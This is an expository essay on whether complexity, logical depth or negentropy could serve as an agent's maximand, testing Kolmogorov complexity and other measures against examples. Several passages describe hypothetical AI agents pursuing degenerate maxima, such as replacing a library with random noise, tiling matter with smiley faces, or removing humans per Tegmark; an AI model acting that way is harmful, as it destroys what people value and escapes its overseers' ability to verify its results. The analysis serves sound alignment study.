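# Whether complexity, logical depth or negentropy can serve as a coherent maximand

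## What a maximand is, and what would make one coherent

A maximand is a quantity that an agent tries to make as large as possible, or should according to an ethical theory. For classical utilitarians the maximand is happiness, and for firms in economics textbooks it is profit. A few writers have proposed complexity, order or energy use instead. In the boldest version of their view, more complexity or energy use always makes the universe better, and human welfare matters only for what it adds to the total.

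The proposals differ in the quantity they pick. In *Universal Ethics*, a 2019 book chapter, Vidal and Delahaye choose logical depth, roughly the computing time it takes to produce an object from its shortest description. They trace an older line of thought, "thermoethics", whose central principle is to make the most of usable energy and waste little of it, to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald in 1912 and Robert Freitas in 1979. The philosopher Luciano Floridi developed a related ethics of information. Effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological growth, aims to follow what *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls the "will of the universe", towards civilizations that capture ever more usable energy. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in a 2009 talk that the most moral goal for an AI is to keep finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. Eric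 Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through each unit of a system's mass. He uses this measure to describe cosmic history, but others have considered it as a guide to value. The physicist Max Tegmark examined several such quantities in 2014, including Giulio Tononi's measure of consciousness, and found none that he would want a powerful agent to pursue.

### Valuing something and maximizing it

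A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. Vidal and Delahaye mention a library's security system, which has little complexity itself but is valuable because it protects books that have a lot. A complexity axiology is a theory of value on which some measure of complexity or order has final value. On such a theory, health and pleasure may still be worth having, but only instrumentally, like the security system.

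Something can have final value without being a maximand. People want a warm house, but not the hottest one possible. King Midas valued gold, and his mistake was to ask for it without limit. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells the Midas story and contrasts it with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that pursuing a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, with no single score to maximize.

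A single score is attractive because it settles every comparison. A shopper who cares about safety, price and sustainability has to decide whether sustainability counts for three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and Heylighen points out that no algorithm supplies those weights. A maximand removes the need to choose them, but it gives a weight of zero to everything it leaves out, so the smallest gain in the maximand justifies any loss of the omitted things. To call complexity a maximand is therefore to say not only that it is good, but also that nothing else with final value can outweigh it and that more of it is always better.

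### Strings, entropy and free energy

Most measures of complexity apply to a description of an object, usually a bit string, which is a finite row of 0s and 1s such as 0110. Texts, genomes and digital photographs all translate into bit strings. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer of 1936, follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, and each such machine does one job. A universal machine, the standard device for working on bit strings, takes in the number *i* of any Turing machine together with a string *x*, and does to *x* what machine *i* would do. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes this as U(⟨*i*, *x*⟩) = T*ᵢ*(*x*). Similarly, a single laptop can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet.

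Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

H = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*),

and no code that a receiver can reliably decode uses fewer bits per outcome on average. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A good code spends one bit on the favourite, two on the second horse and six on each outsider. The average comes to exactly 2 bits, where eight evenly matched horses would need 3. The entropy belongs to the probabilities, so a single result, taken by itself, has none.

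Thermodynamic entropy applies the same idea to matter. A microstate gives the exact condition of every particle, while a macrostate records only coarser facts such as temperature and pressure. Coarse-graining groups microstates into macrostates. If *W* microstates share a macrostate, each has the Boltzmann entropy *k* log *W*, where *k* is a constant that sets the units. In *What is Entropy?*, Baez (2024) describes entropy as the information we lack about a situation but could in principle learn. Hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of entropy per molecule.

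The entropy of an arrangement depends on how the possible arrangements are grouped. Four coins, for example, have 16 possible arrangements of heads and tails. If we group them by the number of heads, "two heads" covers six arrangements and has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, while "four heads" covers one arrangement and has an entropy of zero. If we group them by the first coin alone, every arrangement, including four heads, falls into a class of eight and has an entropy of 3 bits. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) concede that the choice of grouping looks arbitrary but argue that physics usually suggests a natural one, such as averaging over neighbouring regions of space. They also distinguish Boltzmann entropy from Gibbs entropy, which describes an observer's ignorance and so can change while the object stays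 the same. In an example of Gibbs entropy from *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (2017), the unknown information in a book shrinks as somebody reads it.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At a fixed temperature *T* it equals *U* − *TS*, the total energy less the temperature times the entropy. A charged battery has more free energy than a flat one at the same temperature.

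The last notion is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure itself. Heylighen's example is teaching to the test. Exam scores are a fair sign of understanding until teachers start working to raise them. After that, scores can rise without any gain in understanding.

### Tegmark's argument

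The most direct case against a physical maximand is in a short paper about AI. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) asks what final goal one could safely give to a machine far more intelligent than people. He starts from the risk that a goal may become undefined as the machine learns more. Suppose the machine's task is to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it develops a complete science of human beings and finds no souls in it, so its goal no longer refers to anything. "Maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could become undefined in the same way. Tegmark infers that only goals in purely physical terms are sure to stay well defined.

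A fully specified goal for the whole future would define how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement reached earlier will usually not last. A function that scored arrangements for goodness would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), most of which would contain no stars, planets or people. Words like "good" and "beautiful" offer little help because, according to Tegmark, they are products of human evolution and may have no exact definition.

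Some functions of the particle arrangement are exact, however. Entropy is one, given a coarse-graining, and closed systems raise it without any help. In the absence of gravity they end in heat death, a uniform state where nothing more happens, so Tegmark rejects entropy at once. He then lists other quantities that look definable:

- the fraction of all matter that has the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
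- "causal entropy", a quantity due to Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer that stands in for the number of future options open to a system;
- the machine's ability to predict the future, after Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal learning agent;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness, if Tononi is right that it corresponds to integrated information.

None of these seems clearly right to Tegmark. Consciousness comes closest, because a universe without it would have no meaning on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". But he asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than nine billion happy ones. Valuing something again differs from maximizing it, since consciousness may be necessary for anything to matter without being the thing to increase.

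The paper draws two conclusions that differ considerably in strength. The first is that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. The list supports this for the goals the paper considered. The second is that humans appear to be a historical accident and "aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem", so a machine with a rigorous goal could achieve it better by removing them.

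Taken literally, the second conclusion conflicts with the first item on Tegmark's list. If "human" has a physical definition, then the fraction of matter in human form is a well-defined quantity, and it is largest when all matter is human, even though those humans would have nothing to eat or breathe. Any other arrangement of matter can also be made a maximum, by a function that gives it 1 and everything else 0. The claim therefore has to be about quantities whose definitions do not mention humans, and for those it rests on a small sample. Tegmark's list has five entries, and logical depth is not among them. By comparison, John Horgan mentioned a list of 31 definitions of complexity in a 1995 *Scientific American* editorial, according to *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

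A better argument for his pessimism, which does not depend on any list, comes from the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. Its entry *unforeseen maximum* reasons that if the good takes a very long description, a short formula will hardly ever reach its maximum there, just as nobody expects a thousand-byte program to print something close to *Hamlet*. A complexity axiologist would reject the premise, because they hold that the good is simple to state. Some advocates of cosmic complexity or energy use could similarly reject Tegmark's standard of desirability. He counts a goal as desirable only if it guarantees the survival of humanity, but they are prepared to see humanity replaced, so a fair test has to judge a measure by the standards of the people who defend it.

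### Three tests

A measure passes the test of definition if it gives a definite value to every state of the world that its defenders want to rank. Tegmark's souls fail this test. A measure can pass it without being computable, because a quantity can have an exact value that no procedure can calculate in every case. A questioner once suggested to the physicist Charles Bennett that one such quantity must be undefined, since nobody can know whether a given program will ever stop. Bennett replied, in *Complexity in the Universe*, that this makes the quantity uncomputable but still well defined.

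A measure passes the ranking test if it orders familiar things as its own defenders would. Bennett shows that free energy fails this test as a measure of complexity. A vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body, and a bottle of sterile nutrient has more than the bacterial culture that would grow in it from a single cell, yet the body and the culture are more complex. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers humans and AI systems, similarly replaced Shannon entropy in its formulas because television static takes more bits to encode than a sharp photograph.

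A measure passes the test of the maximum if its defenders would want the highest-scoring state that anyone could actually reach. The test is limited to reachable states because some measures grow with the size of the object and have a highest value only for a given stock of matter and energy. *Unforeseen maximum* illustrates the worry behind the test with a designer who tells a machine to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The machine instead converts all the matter it can get into tiny molecular smiley faces. *Edge instantiation*, a related entry, adds that the maximum of a plausible-sounding function may lie at an extreme edge of the possibilities, where the result looks like a very unnatural example of the thing wanted or like no example at all. A degenerate maximum is a highest-scoring state that lacks whatever made the measure attractive.

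These failures call for different responses. A measure that fails on definition gives no value in some cases, and its defenders can often fill the gap by stipulation, for instance by fixing a coarse-graining. That choice then matters morally, because in the four-coin example it determines whether four heads ranks lowest or equal with every other outcome. A measure that fails on ranking is well defined but measures the wrong thing, so its defenders must either find another measure or change their minds about nitroglycerine. A measure can fail on the maximum and still pass the other two tests. The number of smiles in a town, for example, is definite and may well track how happy its people are. Such a measure can still be a useful sign of value, or even one value among several, but its defenders can no longer claim that more of it is better without limit.

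### Eight test objects

Using a fixed set of examples makes it harder to pick only the cases that favor a measure. Bennett comments on most of the examples below, and Vidal and Delahaye supply the view of libraries. The three strings have the same length, so any difference in their scores comes from their pattern.

| Object | Specification | What defenders of complexity expect |
|---|---|---|
| String of zeros | one million 0s | very low |
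| Coin-toss string | one million fair tosses, written as 0s and 1s | low, despite its unpredictability |
| Digits of pi | the first million binary digits | higher than either of the other strings |
| Crystal | one regular lattice repeated throughout | low, despite its long-range order |
| Gas | hydrogen at equilibrium at room temperature | low |
| Bacterial culture | a bottle of nutrient some time after one cell entered it | much higher than the sterile bottle |
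| Library | many different books, with some duplicates | high, with little added by the duplicates |
| Human being | one living adult | high, and above a vat of nitroglycerine |

Several of these are hard to get right together. The zeros and the coin tosses lie at opposite ends of any scale of randomness, yet both should score low. The digits of pi look like coin tosses, though a short program prints them. To Bennett, one bacterium seems much more complex than none and only slightly less complex than the bottle of its descendants, so a measure that simply adds up over cells gets the culture wrong.

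The physical objects must also be encoded as strings before a measure on strings can score them. For the gas, one could divide the container into small cells and write 1 for each cell that holds a molecule and 0 for each empty cell. Smaller cells give a longer string, with more random detail, from the same gas.

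## Kolmogorov complexity and the problem of random noise

One way to put a number on the complexity of a string is to ask how long its shortest exact description is. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the mid-1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine *U* print *x* and stop:

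K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* },

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes it roughly as the compressed size of a file. Unlike a real compression tool, though, K assumes no particular method. Any program that prints the string counts, however long it runs. The choice of universal machine shifts the values by a constant, which matters little for the long strings considered here.

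The three test strings show what K measures. A program for a million zeros needs an instruction to keep printing 0 and the number of repetitions, which takes 20 bits in binary, so the whole program might be about a hundred bits long. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first million binary digits of pi, because formulas for pi are also short. For a million coin tosses, a program can almost never do better than contain the whole string and copy it out, which takes a little over a million bits.

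K fails the ranking test. Defenders of complexity expect the zeros and the tosses to score low and pi to score higher than both, but K scores pi close to the zeros and the tosses hundreds of times higher. A low score can also be hard to recognize. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann pointed out in an interview that somebody who received the second million bits of pi might well take them for a random sequence until they got a hint.

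### Almost every string is close to the maximum

A counting argument shows how common high scores are. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one *n*-bit string in 2ᶜ has a program more than *c* bits shorter than the string.

With *c* = 7 the fraction is below 1%. With *c* = 20 it is below one in a million, so a million fair tosses will almost certainly have a K of at least 999,980. Because of the print program, no million-bit string can have a K much above a million. Shen imagines a company that claims its software can shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size, which the counting argument shows is impossible.

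A maximizer can therefore reach the top of the scale very easily, because nearly every string is already there. The rare exceptions include all the texts, images and programs that people care about.

### Overwriting the library

Comparing a library with noise requires knowing how far English text can be compressed. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this from how well people can guess it. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a subject guessing an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and being told the correct letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. An exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could recover the whole passage from the letters the subject missed and their positions, so these contain all its information. Shannon concluded from similar experiments, in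 which subjects saw up to 100 earlier letters, that literary English carries about one bit per letter, compared with the 4.75 bits that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry.

Later estimates have stayed at about one bit per letter. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits and argues for 1.1 or less. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites 1.22 bits from a 2019 guessing experiment and expects more refined measurements to be lower. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced the human guessers with language models. The models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters of context and kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so one bit per letter may be too high for a whole book.

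These are entropies, which describe probability distributions, while K is the complexity of a particular text. Brudno's theorem connects the two. As Shalizi's notes on *Algorithmic Information Theory* explain, K grows at the source's entropy rate for almost every sequence from a well-behaved random source. English is only loosely such a source, but a language model gives a more direct upper bound on K, because a program that outputs the text can contain the model and the text encoded with it.

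A library of a million different books with 500,000 characters each, stored at 8 bits per character, fills 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. At one bit of information per character, its K is about 500 billion bits. Including a language model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would add only 3%. The same storage filled with coin tosses has a K of about 4 trillion bits, eight times as much. If the text were encoded at 4.75 bits per character instead, coin tosses filling the same space would still have almost five times the library's K.

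An agent that maximizes K would therefore replace every book in the library with random noise. Each replacement adds 3.5 million bits to the total, no matter how many books the agent has already replaced.

A second copy of a book rightly adds almost nothing to a library's K, because the program only needs an instruction to print the book again. But Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* also describes Jorge Luis Borges's "Library of Babel", which holds every possible book. Its K is far lower than that of an ordinary library, because a short program can run through all combinations of letters. Maximizing K would therefore require leaving the collection incomplete.

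If the agent can rearrange matter as well as data, it can reach a much higher K than a disk of coin tosses has. Bennett notes that in any collection of states with a concise description, such as a system at a given temperature, the average K is very close to the statistical entropy. At Baez's figure of 23 bits per molecule, a gram of hydrogen at room temperature has about 7 × 10²⁴ bits, more than a trillion times the capacity of the library's disks. For a fixed stock of matter and energy, maximizing K thus amounts to maximizing entropy. Tegmark did not include K in his list of possible goals, but his reason for rejecting entropy, heat death, applies equally to K.

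### Frozen accidents

Bennett argues that K fails to measure organization even in organized things, as well as in noise. A genome has to build a viable organism, and this requirement restricts which letters can go where. The more it restricts them, the less additional information is needed to specify the sequence. If viability fixed every letter, a program could in principle state the requirement and search for the one sequence that met it, so K would be low however well organized the organism was.

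Many positions in real genomes could have been different. As evidence, Bennett cites noncoding DNA and the differences of several percent between species in proteins that apparently have the same function. He calls such details "frozen accidents" because evolution could just as well have gone another way, but the result has been copied ever since. On his account, a genome's Kolmogorov complexity measures how much of its sequence is not determined by the need for viability, so it reflects the genome's residual randomness.

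The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so a random sequence of the same length would have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 6 billion bits. No genome of that length that builds a person could score noticeably higher, and any regularity in it lowers the score. Kolmogorov complexity also gives no reason to prefer a genome's frozen accidents, the chance events preserved by evolution, to fresh noise, since a new random sequence contains at least as many accidents and has no evolutionary history. Someone might value frozen accidents for themselves because they help distinguish one species from another, but this measure doesn't support that preference.

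### What a maximizer can know about its score

K is well defined, because every string has a shortest program that prints it. However, no algorithm can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program could, and that it took up a million bits together with the few extra instructions needed to go through all strings in order, stop at the first with a K above one billion, and print it. Writing the number one billion into the program takes about 60 bits. A program of just over a million bits would then print a string whose shortest program is more than a billion bits long, which is a contradiction.

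The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bédard states with the nineteen-syllable phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less".

K can still be approximated from above by running all programs for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed *x* so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(*x*), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that will print *x* may still be running. A short program is therefore enough to show that a string is simple, but showing that a string is complex requires ruling out every short program.

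Chaitin proved that this is a limit on mathematics as well as on computers. His proof assumes a formal system, such as standard set theory, whose theorems are true and which lets a program list them all. For any number *k*, a program can search those theorems for one of the form "K(*y*) > *k*" and print *y* if it finds one. This program has to contain the axioms and *k*, but *k* takes only about 2 log₂ *k* bits, so for large enough *k* the whole program is shorter than *k* bits. If it found such a theorem, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So for such *k* the system cannot prove "K(*y*) > *k*" for any string *y*, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

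Shen estimates that the threshold is at most about 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and machine. Chaitin took the threshold as a measure of how much information the system contains. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen that the threshold depends strongly on the machine used to define K. This objection applies to the interpretation of the threshold and does not affect the validity of the theorem.

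These results do not stop anyone from maximizing K. By the counting argument, the chance that a million fair coin tosses have a K below 100,000 is less than 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An agent that tossed the coins itself can be practically certain of a high score, though it can never prove it. It does need real randomness. The output of a pseudo-random generator looks random, but the generator and its short seed together form a program for that output, so a terabyte of it may have a K of only a few thousand bits. A cleverer algorithm cannot replace the coin tosses either. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that one can calculate a threshold from a theory's axioms, but that no algorithm can then supply, for every such theory, a string whose K exceeds it.

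The difficulty mainly affects anyone who has to check the result. An overseer who receives a full disk and no record of how the agent filled it cannot certify that its K is high, since the disk might contain digits of pi. The usual way to prove that the disk has a higher K than the library would be to find a number that the disk's K exceeds and the library's does not. Beyond the threshold, there is no proof that the disk's K exceeds such a number. This is awkward for an ethical theory, which would rank the two states but leave its followers unable to prove the ranking in a particular case. The ranking itself is a much bigger problem, because it favours the noise and is very probably correct by the standard of K.

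### Replies on behalf of complexity

Defenders of complexity can answer that nobody serious proposes K as a measure of value, and they are right about the main proposals. Vidal and Delahaye chose logical depth. Scientists who study complexity have long made the same criticism of K. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, a reprint of lectures from 1989, calls it "just a measure of randomness" for the self-organizing systems he was interested in. Shalizi, in *Complexity Measures* (1999), jokes that researchers solemnly take it out, exhibit it and put it away again as useless for any practical application. The noise case therefore doesn't refute any actual complexity axiology, but it does refute the looser claim that a universe is better the more information it contains, unless whoever makes the claim specifies which information they mean.

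Another reply keeps K but limits how much of it counts. Suppose that value stops rising at 500 billion bits, the score of the library. This removes the incentive to overwrite everything, but noise is still the way to reach the limit with the least storage. An agent could do it with 62.5 gigabytes of coin tosses, an eighth of the library's storage, and would have no reason to prefer the books. Aiming for a middling score doesn't help either, because 500,000 coin tosses followed by 500,000 zeros have about half the maximum K for their length.

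Measuring K per stored bit makes the problem worse. The library scores one eighth of a bit per stored bit, while coin tosses score a full bit, the maximum. Grassberger notes that for nearly all sequences from a stationary random source, K per symbol equals the entropy rate. An average also ignores size, so an agent could raise it by deleting the library and keeping a single page of random digits.

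A better repair has to give noise a low score in the first place, and most later measures were designed to do so. Because they were designed for this, their success with coin tosses is no evidence that they also avoid other degenerate maxima. Bennett considered one such measure, the information that distant parts of an object share, which is the number of bits saved by describing the parts together instead of separately. Two independent coin-toss strings share almost no information, while two cells from opposite ends of an animal share its genome, which he estimated to contain at least a hundred million bits of frozen accidents.

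Bennett rejected this measure because trivial processes can produce large amounts of it quickly. Smashing a piece of glass with a hammer creates many pairs of random surfaces that fit each other. Copying random DNA with enzymes and stirring the solution has a similar effect, since two spoonfuls then contain measurably less than twice the entropy of one. An agent could fill half of the library's disks with coin tosses and copy them to the other half. The two halves would then share 2 trillion bits, while two halves of the library could share at most about 250 billion, the Kolmogorov complexity of either half. An agent maximizing this measure would therefore still overwrite the books.

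## Measures that peak between order and randomness

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for a gas and low for a crystal. Many scientists wanted a measure that is low for both and high for things in between, such as living organisms or, in one of Grassberger's examples, the turbulent eddies around Jupiter's red spot. Theories of taste use a similar curve, on which people like patterns that are neither monotonous nor chaotic. An agent that maximizes such a measure cannot get a high score by filling everything with random bits. Its behavior would depend on exactly where the measure peaks.

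### The edge of chaos

Part of the idea's appeal came from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together at every step. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The automaton's rule is a table that gives a cell's next value for every possible pattern of the cell and its neighbours. Christopher Langton, who studied artificial life, described such rules by a single number, λ (lambda). For two-valued cells, λ is the fraction of table entries that give a 1.

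*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes how Langton sampled rules at random while raising λ from zero. At first the patterns froze. As λ rose, they repeated in short cycles, then formed long-lived structures that were neither periodic nor random, and finally became chaotic. With two-valued cells, the same stages follow in reverse order above λ = 1/2, because swapping all 0s and 1s turns one half of the scale into the other. Langton proposed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the transition to chaos, because computation needs both memory and communication and he expected to find the two together there.

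In 1988 Norman Packard claimed that evolution moves towards this transition. He used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of rules on a task, discards the worst and replaces them with mutated recombinations of the others. The task was to turn every cell in a row to 1 if the row started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 otherwise. The starting population was spread evenly over all values of λ. After 100 generations most rules had λ values around 0.24 or 0.83, close to the two values where Packard located the transition.

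Mitchell and her co-authors could not reproduce this result. They ran the algorithm 30 times for 100 generations each, with 100 rules in each population, and tested every rule on 300 random starting rows of 149 cells. The rules' λ values clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up in Packard's two regions. The best evolved rules scored about 0.95. A rule other researchers had designed by hand scored 0.98, and its λ is exactly 1/2, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range.

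Good rules can be expected near 1/2 because the task treats 0s and 1s alike, and a rule that mostly gives 0s will shrink the majority in some rows that have more 1s. A task with a different threshold would favour a different λ. Populations also drifted towards 1/2 by chance, even when the experimenters switched selection off, because the vast majority of possible rules have a λ close to 1/2. Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's results were different. They did not have all his settings, and adding a mechanism like the one he had used to keep the population diverse made little difference.

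The failed replication removes the evidence for Packard's claim but does not refute it, because this task would favour rules near 1/2 whether or not other computations need the edge of chaos. More generally, λ describes the average behaviour of many rules, and at intermediate values individual rules differ widely from that average. We can therefore infer little about what a particular system can do from its position between order and chaos.

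### Entropy times distance from uniformity

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet built the low end points directly into a formula. In *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, a paper of 1995, they start from a perfect crystal, which is almost always in one state, and an ideal gas, which is equally likely to be in any of its states. Entropy is close to zero for the crystal and at its maximum for the gas. The distance from a uniform distribution, which they call disequilibrium, is large for the crystal and zero for the gas. Multiplying the two gives a quantity that vanishes for both:

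C = H · D, with H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *N* and D = Σ (*pᵢ* − 1/*N*)².

Here *N* is the number of possible states and *pᵢ* is the probability of state *i*. Dividing by log *N* keeps H between 0 and 1. D is the probability that two independent observations find the system in the same state, minus 1/*N*.

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010) show that, for any given entropy, this formula gives the highest score to a distribution with one favoured state and equal probabilities for all the others. Let the favoured state have probability *p*. When *N* is very large, H approaches 1 − *p*, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the times when the system is in another state, and D approaches *p*². The score then approaches *p*²(1 − *p*). Its slope, 2*p* − 3*p*², is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the score peaks at 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148.

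An agent could reach this maximum with a disk and a die. On a roll of one to four it fills the disk with zeros, and on a five or six it fills it with the results of coin tosses. The measure was supposed to rank both results at the bottom, and only the lottery between them scores high. A library scores low however one describes it. If its contents are fixed, it is always in the same state and its entropy is zero. If it is treated as a random draw from all the libraries that people might have written, two draws will practically never agree, so D is almost zero.

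Physicists criticized the measure for other reasons. In *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield apply it, without dividing by log *N*, to a set of independent biased coins. They think the set should have no complexity, since knowing how one coin lands doesn't help predict another, or at least that six coins should be twice as complex as three. For coins that land heads nine times out of ten, the formula gives 0.60 for three coins, 0.81 for six and about a ten-millionth for a hundred. They also prove that the score approaches zero as a chain of symbols grows longer, provided each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones and every symbol can eventually follow every other. This applies to all one-dimensional magnets with short-range forces of finite strength, even though their structure changes considerably with temperature.

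The physicist Mark Perakh defends the measure in *Defining Complexity*. He accepts that it does not grow in proportion to a system's size but says that it still grows. The hundred coins show that this is not always true. His better argument is that no definition of complexity is perfect and only applications can show whether this one is useful. But an agent that maximizes the measure will look for exactly the cases where it misleads, whereas a physicist can stop using it there.

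Feldman and Crutchfield also tried to repair the measure by replacing D with the number of bits by which the system's entropy falls short of the maximum, a distance that grows with the system. For a long string of 0s and 1s with an entropy of *h* bits per digit, the new score is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*). They call it "over-universal" because it depends only on how random the string is. The score peaks at *h* = 1/2, which an agent can reach by tossing a coin for every second digit and setting the rest to 0. English text stored at 8 bits per character has an *h* of about 1/8 and gets less than half the top score.

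### Memory and endless loops

Another measure, statistical complexity, is the amount of information about a process's past that is needed for the best possible prediction of its future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same odds for everything that may follow. Statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of these causal states.

Both extremes score zero because each has only one causal state. In a series of fair coin tosses, every history gives the same odds for the next toss, and in a series of zeros, the next symbol is always zero. An alternating series, 010101…, has two equally common causal states and scores 1 bit. In general, a fixed cycle that repeats every *N* steps has *N* equally common causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and scores log₂ *N* bits.

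Feldman and Crutchfield give the same value for a related measure, excess entropy, which is the information that one half of an infinite sequence contains about the other half. They count it as an advantage that this measure distinguishes between cycles of different lengths, and a cycle of 1,729 steps, which scores about 10.8 bits, does take more memory to produce than a constant. But a cycle's score depends only on its length, which is a drawback in a guide to value. Reading the library's million books aloud from beginning to end, over and over, would produce a cycle of 500 billion characters with a score of about 39 bits, the same as a repeated recording of 500 billion random letters.

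There is no upper limit to such scores. A counter with a million binary digits, which adds 1 at every step and returns to zero after the largest number, has a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and scores a million bits. If observers can see a machine's whole memory, its score can't exceed the size of that memory, so the counter already has the maximum score for its memory size. An agent could keep raising the score by adding digits until it ran out of matter to build them from. The logistic map, a one-line formula used as a simple model of population growth, has a setting at which its cycles become infinitely long, and Feldman and Crutchfield note that excess entropy is infinite there although the sequence is perfectly predictable.

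Measures based on symbol frequencies also give the wrong score to the digits of pi. As Grassberger points out, all digits, pairs and triples appear equally often, so these measures score the digits close to zero, as they do coin tosses.

### Information shared between distant parts

Excess entropy is a form of mutual information, which Bennett rejected as a measure of complexity because shattered glass and copied random DNA also have a lot of it. But he saw a good deal in its favour. It distinguishes a crystal from an organism. Distant regions of a crystal of *N* atoms share the orientation of the lattice, but heat and quantum effects limit its precision to about log *N* bits. For 10²³ atoms that is about 76 bits, compared with the hundred million or more that Bennett estimates for two cells from the same animal. Mutual information also deals with the problem of encoding the gas, because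 the information shared by distant parts of the gas approaches a fixed value as the cells used to encode it get smaller.

The measure also gives a sensible result for the bacterial culture, because the culture's two halves share a genome and more copies of it add little to what the halves share.

Bennett's objection to the glass and the DNA soup is based on a "slow growth law". He holds that complexity, however one defines it, can increase slowly, as in the origin of life, but is very unlikely to increase rapidly. Perakh complains that Bennett never says how quick is too quick and supports the law with only a couple of examples, which is a fair objection to it as a law of physics. Even without the law, the glass and the soup are a serious problem for a maximand, because an agent will take the easiest way to raise its score. The information that two samples of powdered glass share is proportional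 to the area of matching surface between them, so the agent would have a reason to keep breaking glass.

A variant compares different times instead of different places. Light-cone complexity, which Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger proposed in 2004, is the mutual information between everything in the past that could have influenced a point and everything in the future that the point could influence. It is low for dull processes, which have little to predict, and for very random ones, in which the past doesn't help predict the future. Aaronson and colleagues found that it goes wrong for a cup of fully mixed coffee and cream where only one particle moves at a time. The past then predicts almost everything about the future, but only because the random arrangement stays nearly the same.

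A disk of coin tosses that nobody touches is an extreme version of this. Its contents will be the same tomorrow as they are today, so its past and future share as many bits as the disk can hold. The library on the same disk would share only about an eighth as many, so unchanging noise again scores higher on this measure. Aaronson and his co-authors expect that a suitable change to the definition would deal with their case.

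### The coffee automaton

The same paper contains the best-known experiment on complexity between order and disorder. The universe began in a smooth, simple state, and physicists expect it to be uniform and simple again in about 10¹⁰⁰ years, with stars, planets and living things in between. Aaronson and his co-authors wanted to know whether they could measure a similar rise and fall in complexity in a much smaller closed system, a simulated cup of coffee.

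The cup is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the program picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. In a second version the cream particles do not interact, so any number can share a cell, and each particle moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step.

To measure complexity, the researchers first blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the small square around it. They then classed each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and compressed the result with gzip, a standard file-compression program. They used the compressed file's size to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the blurred picture, which they call "apparent complexity". They used the compressed size of the unblurred picture to estimate entropy.

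In both versions, entropy rose throughout, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak's height grew in proportion to the grid's side length, while the maximum entropy grew in proportion to the grid's area.

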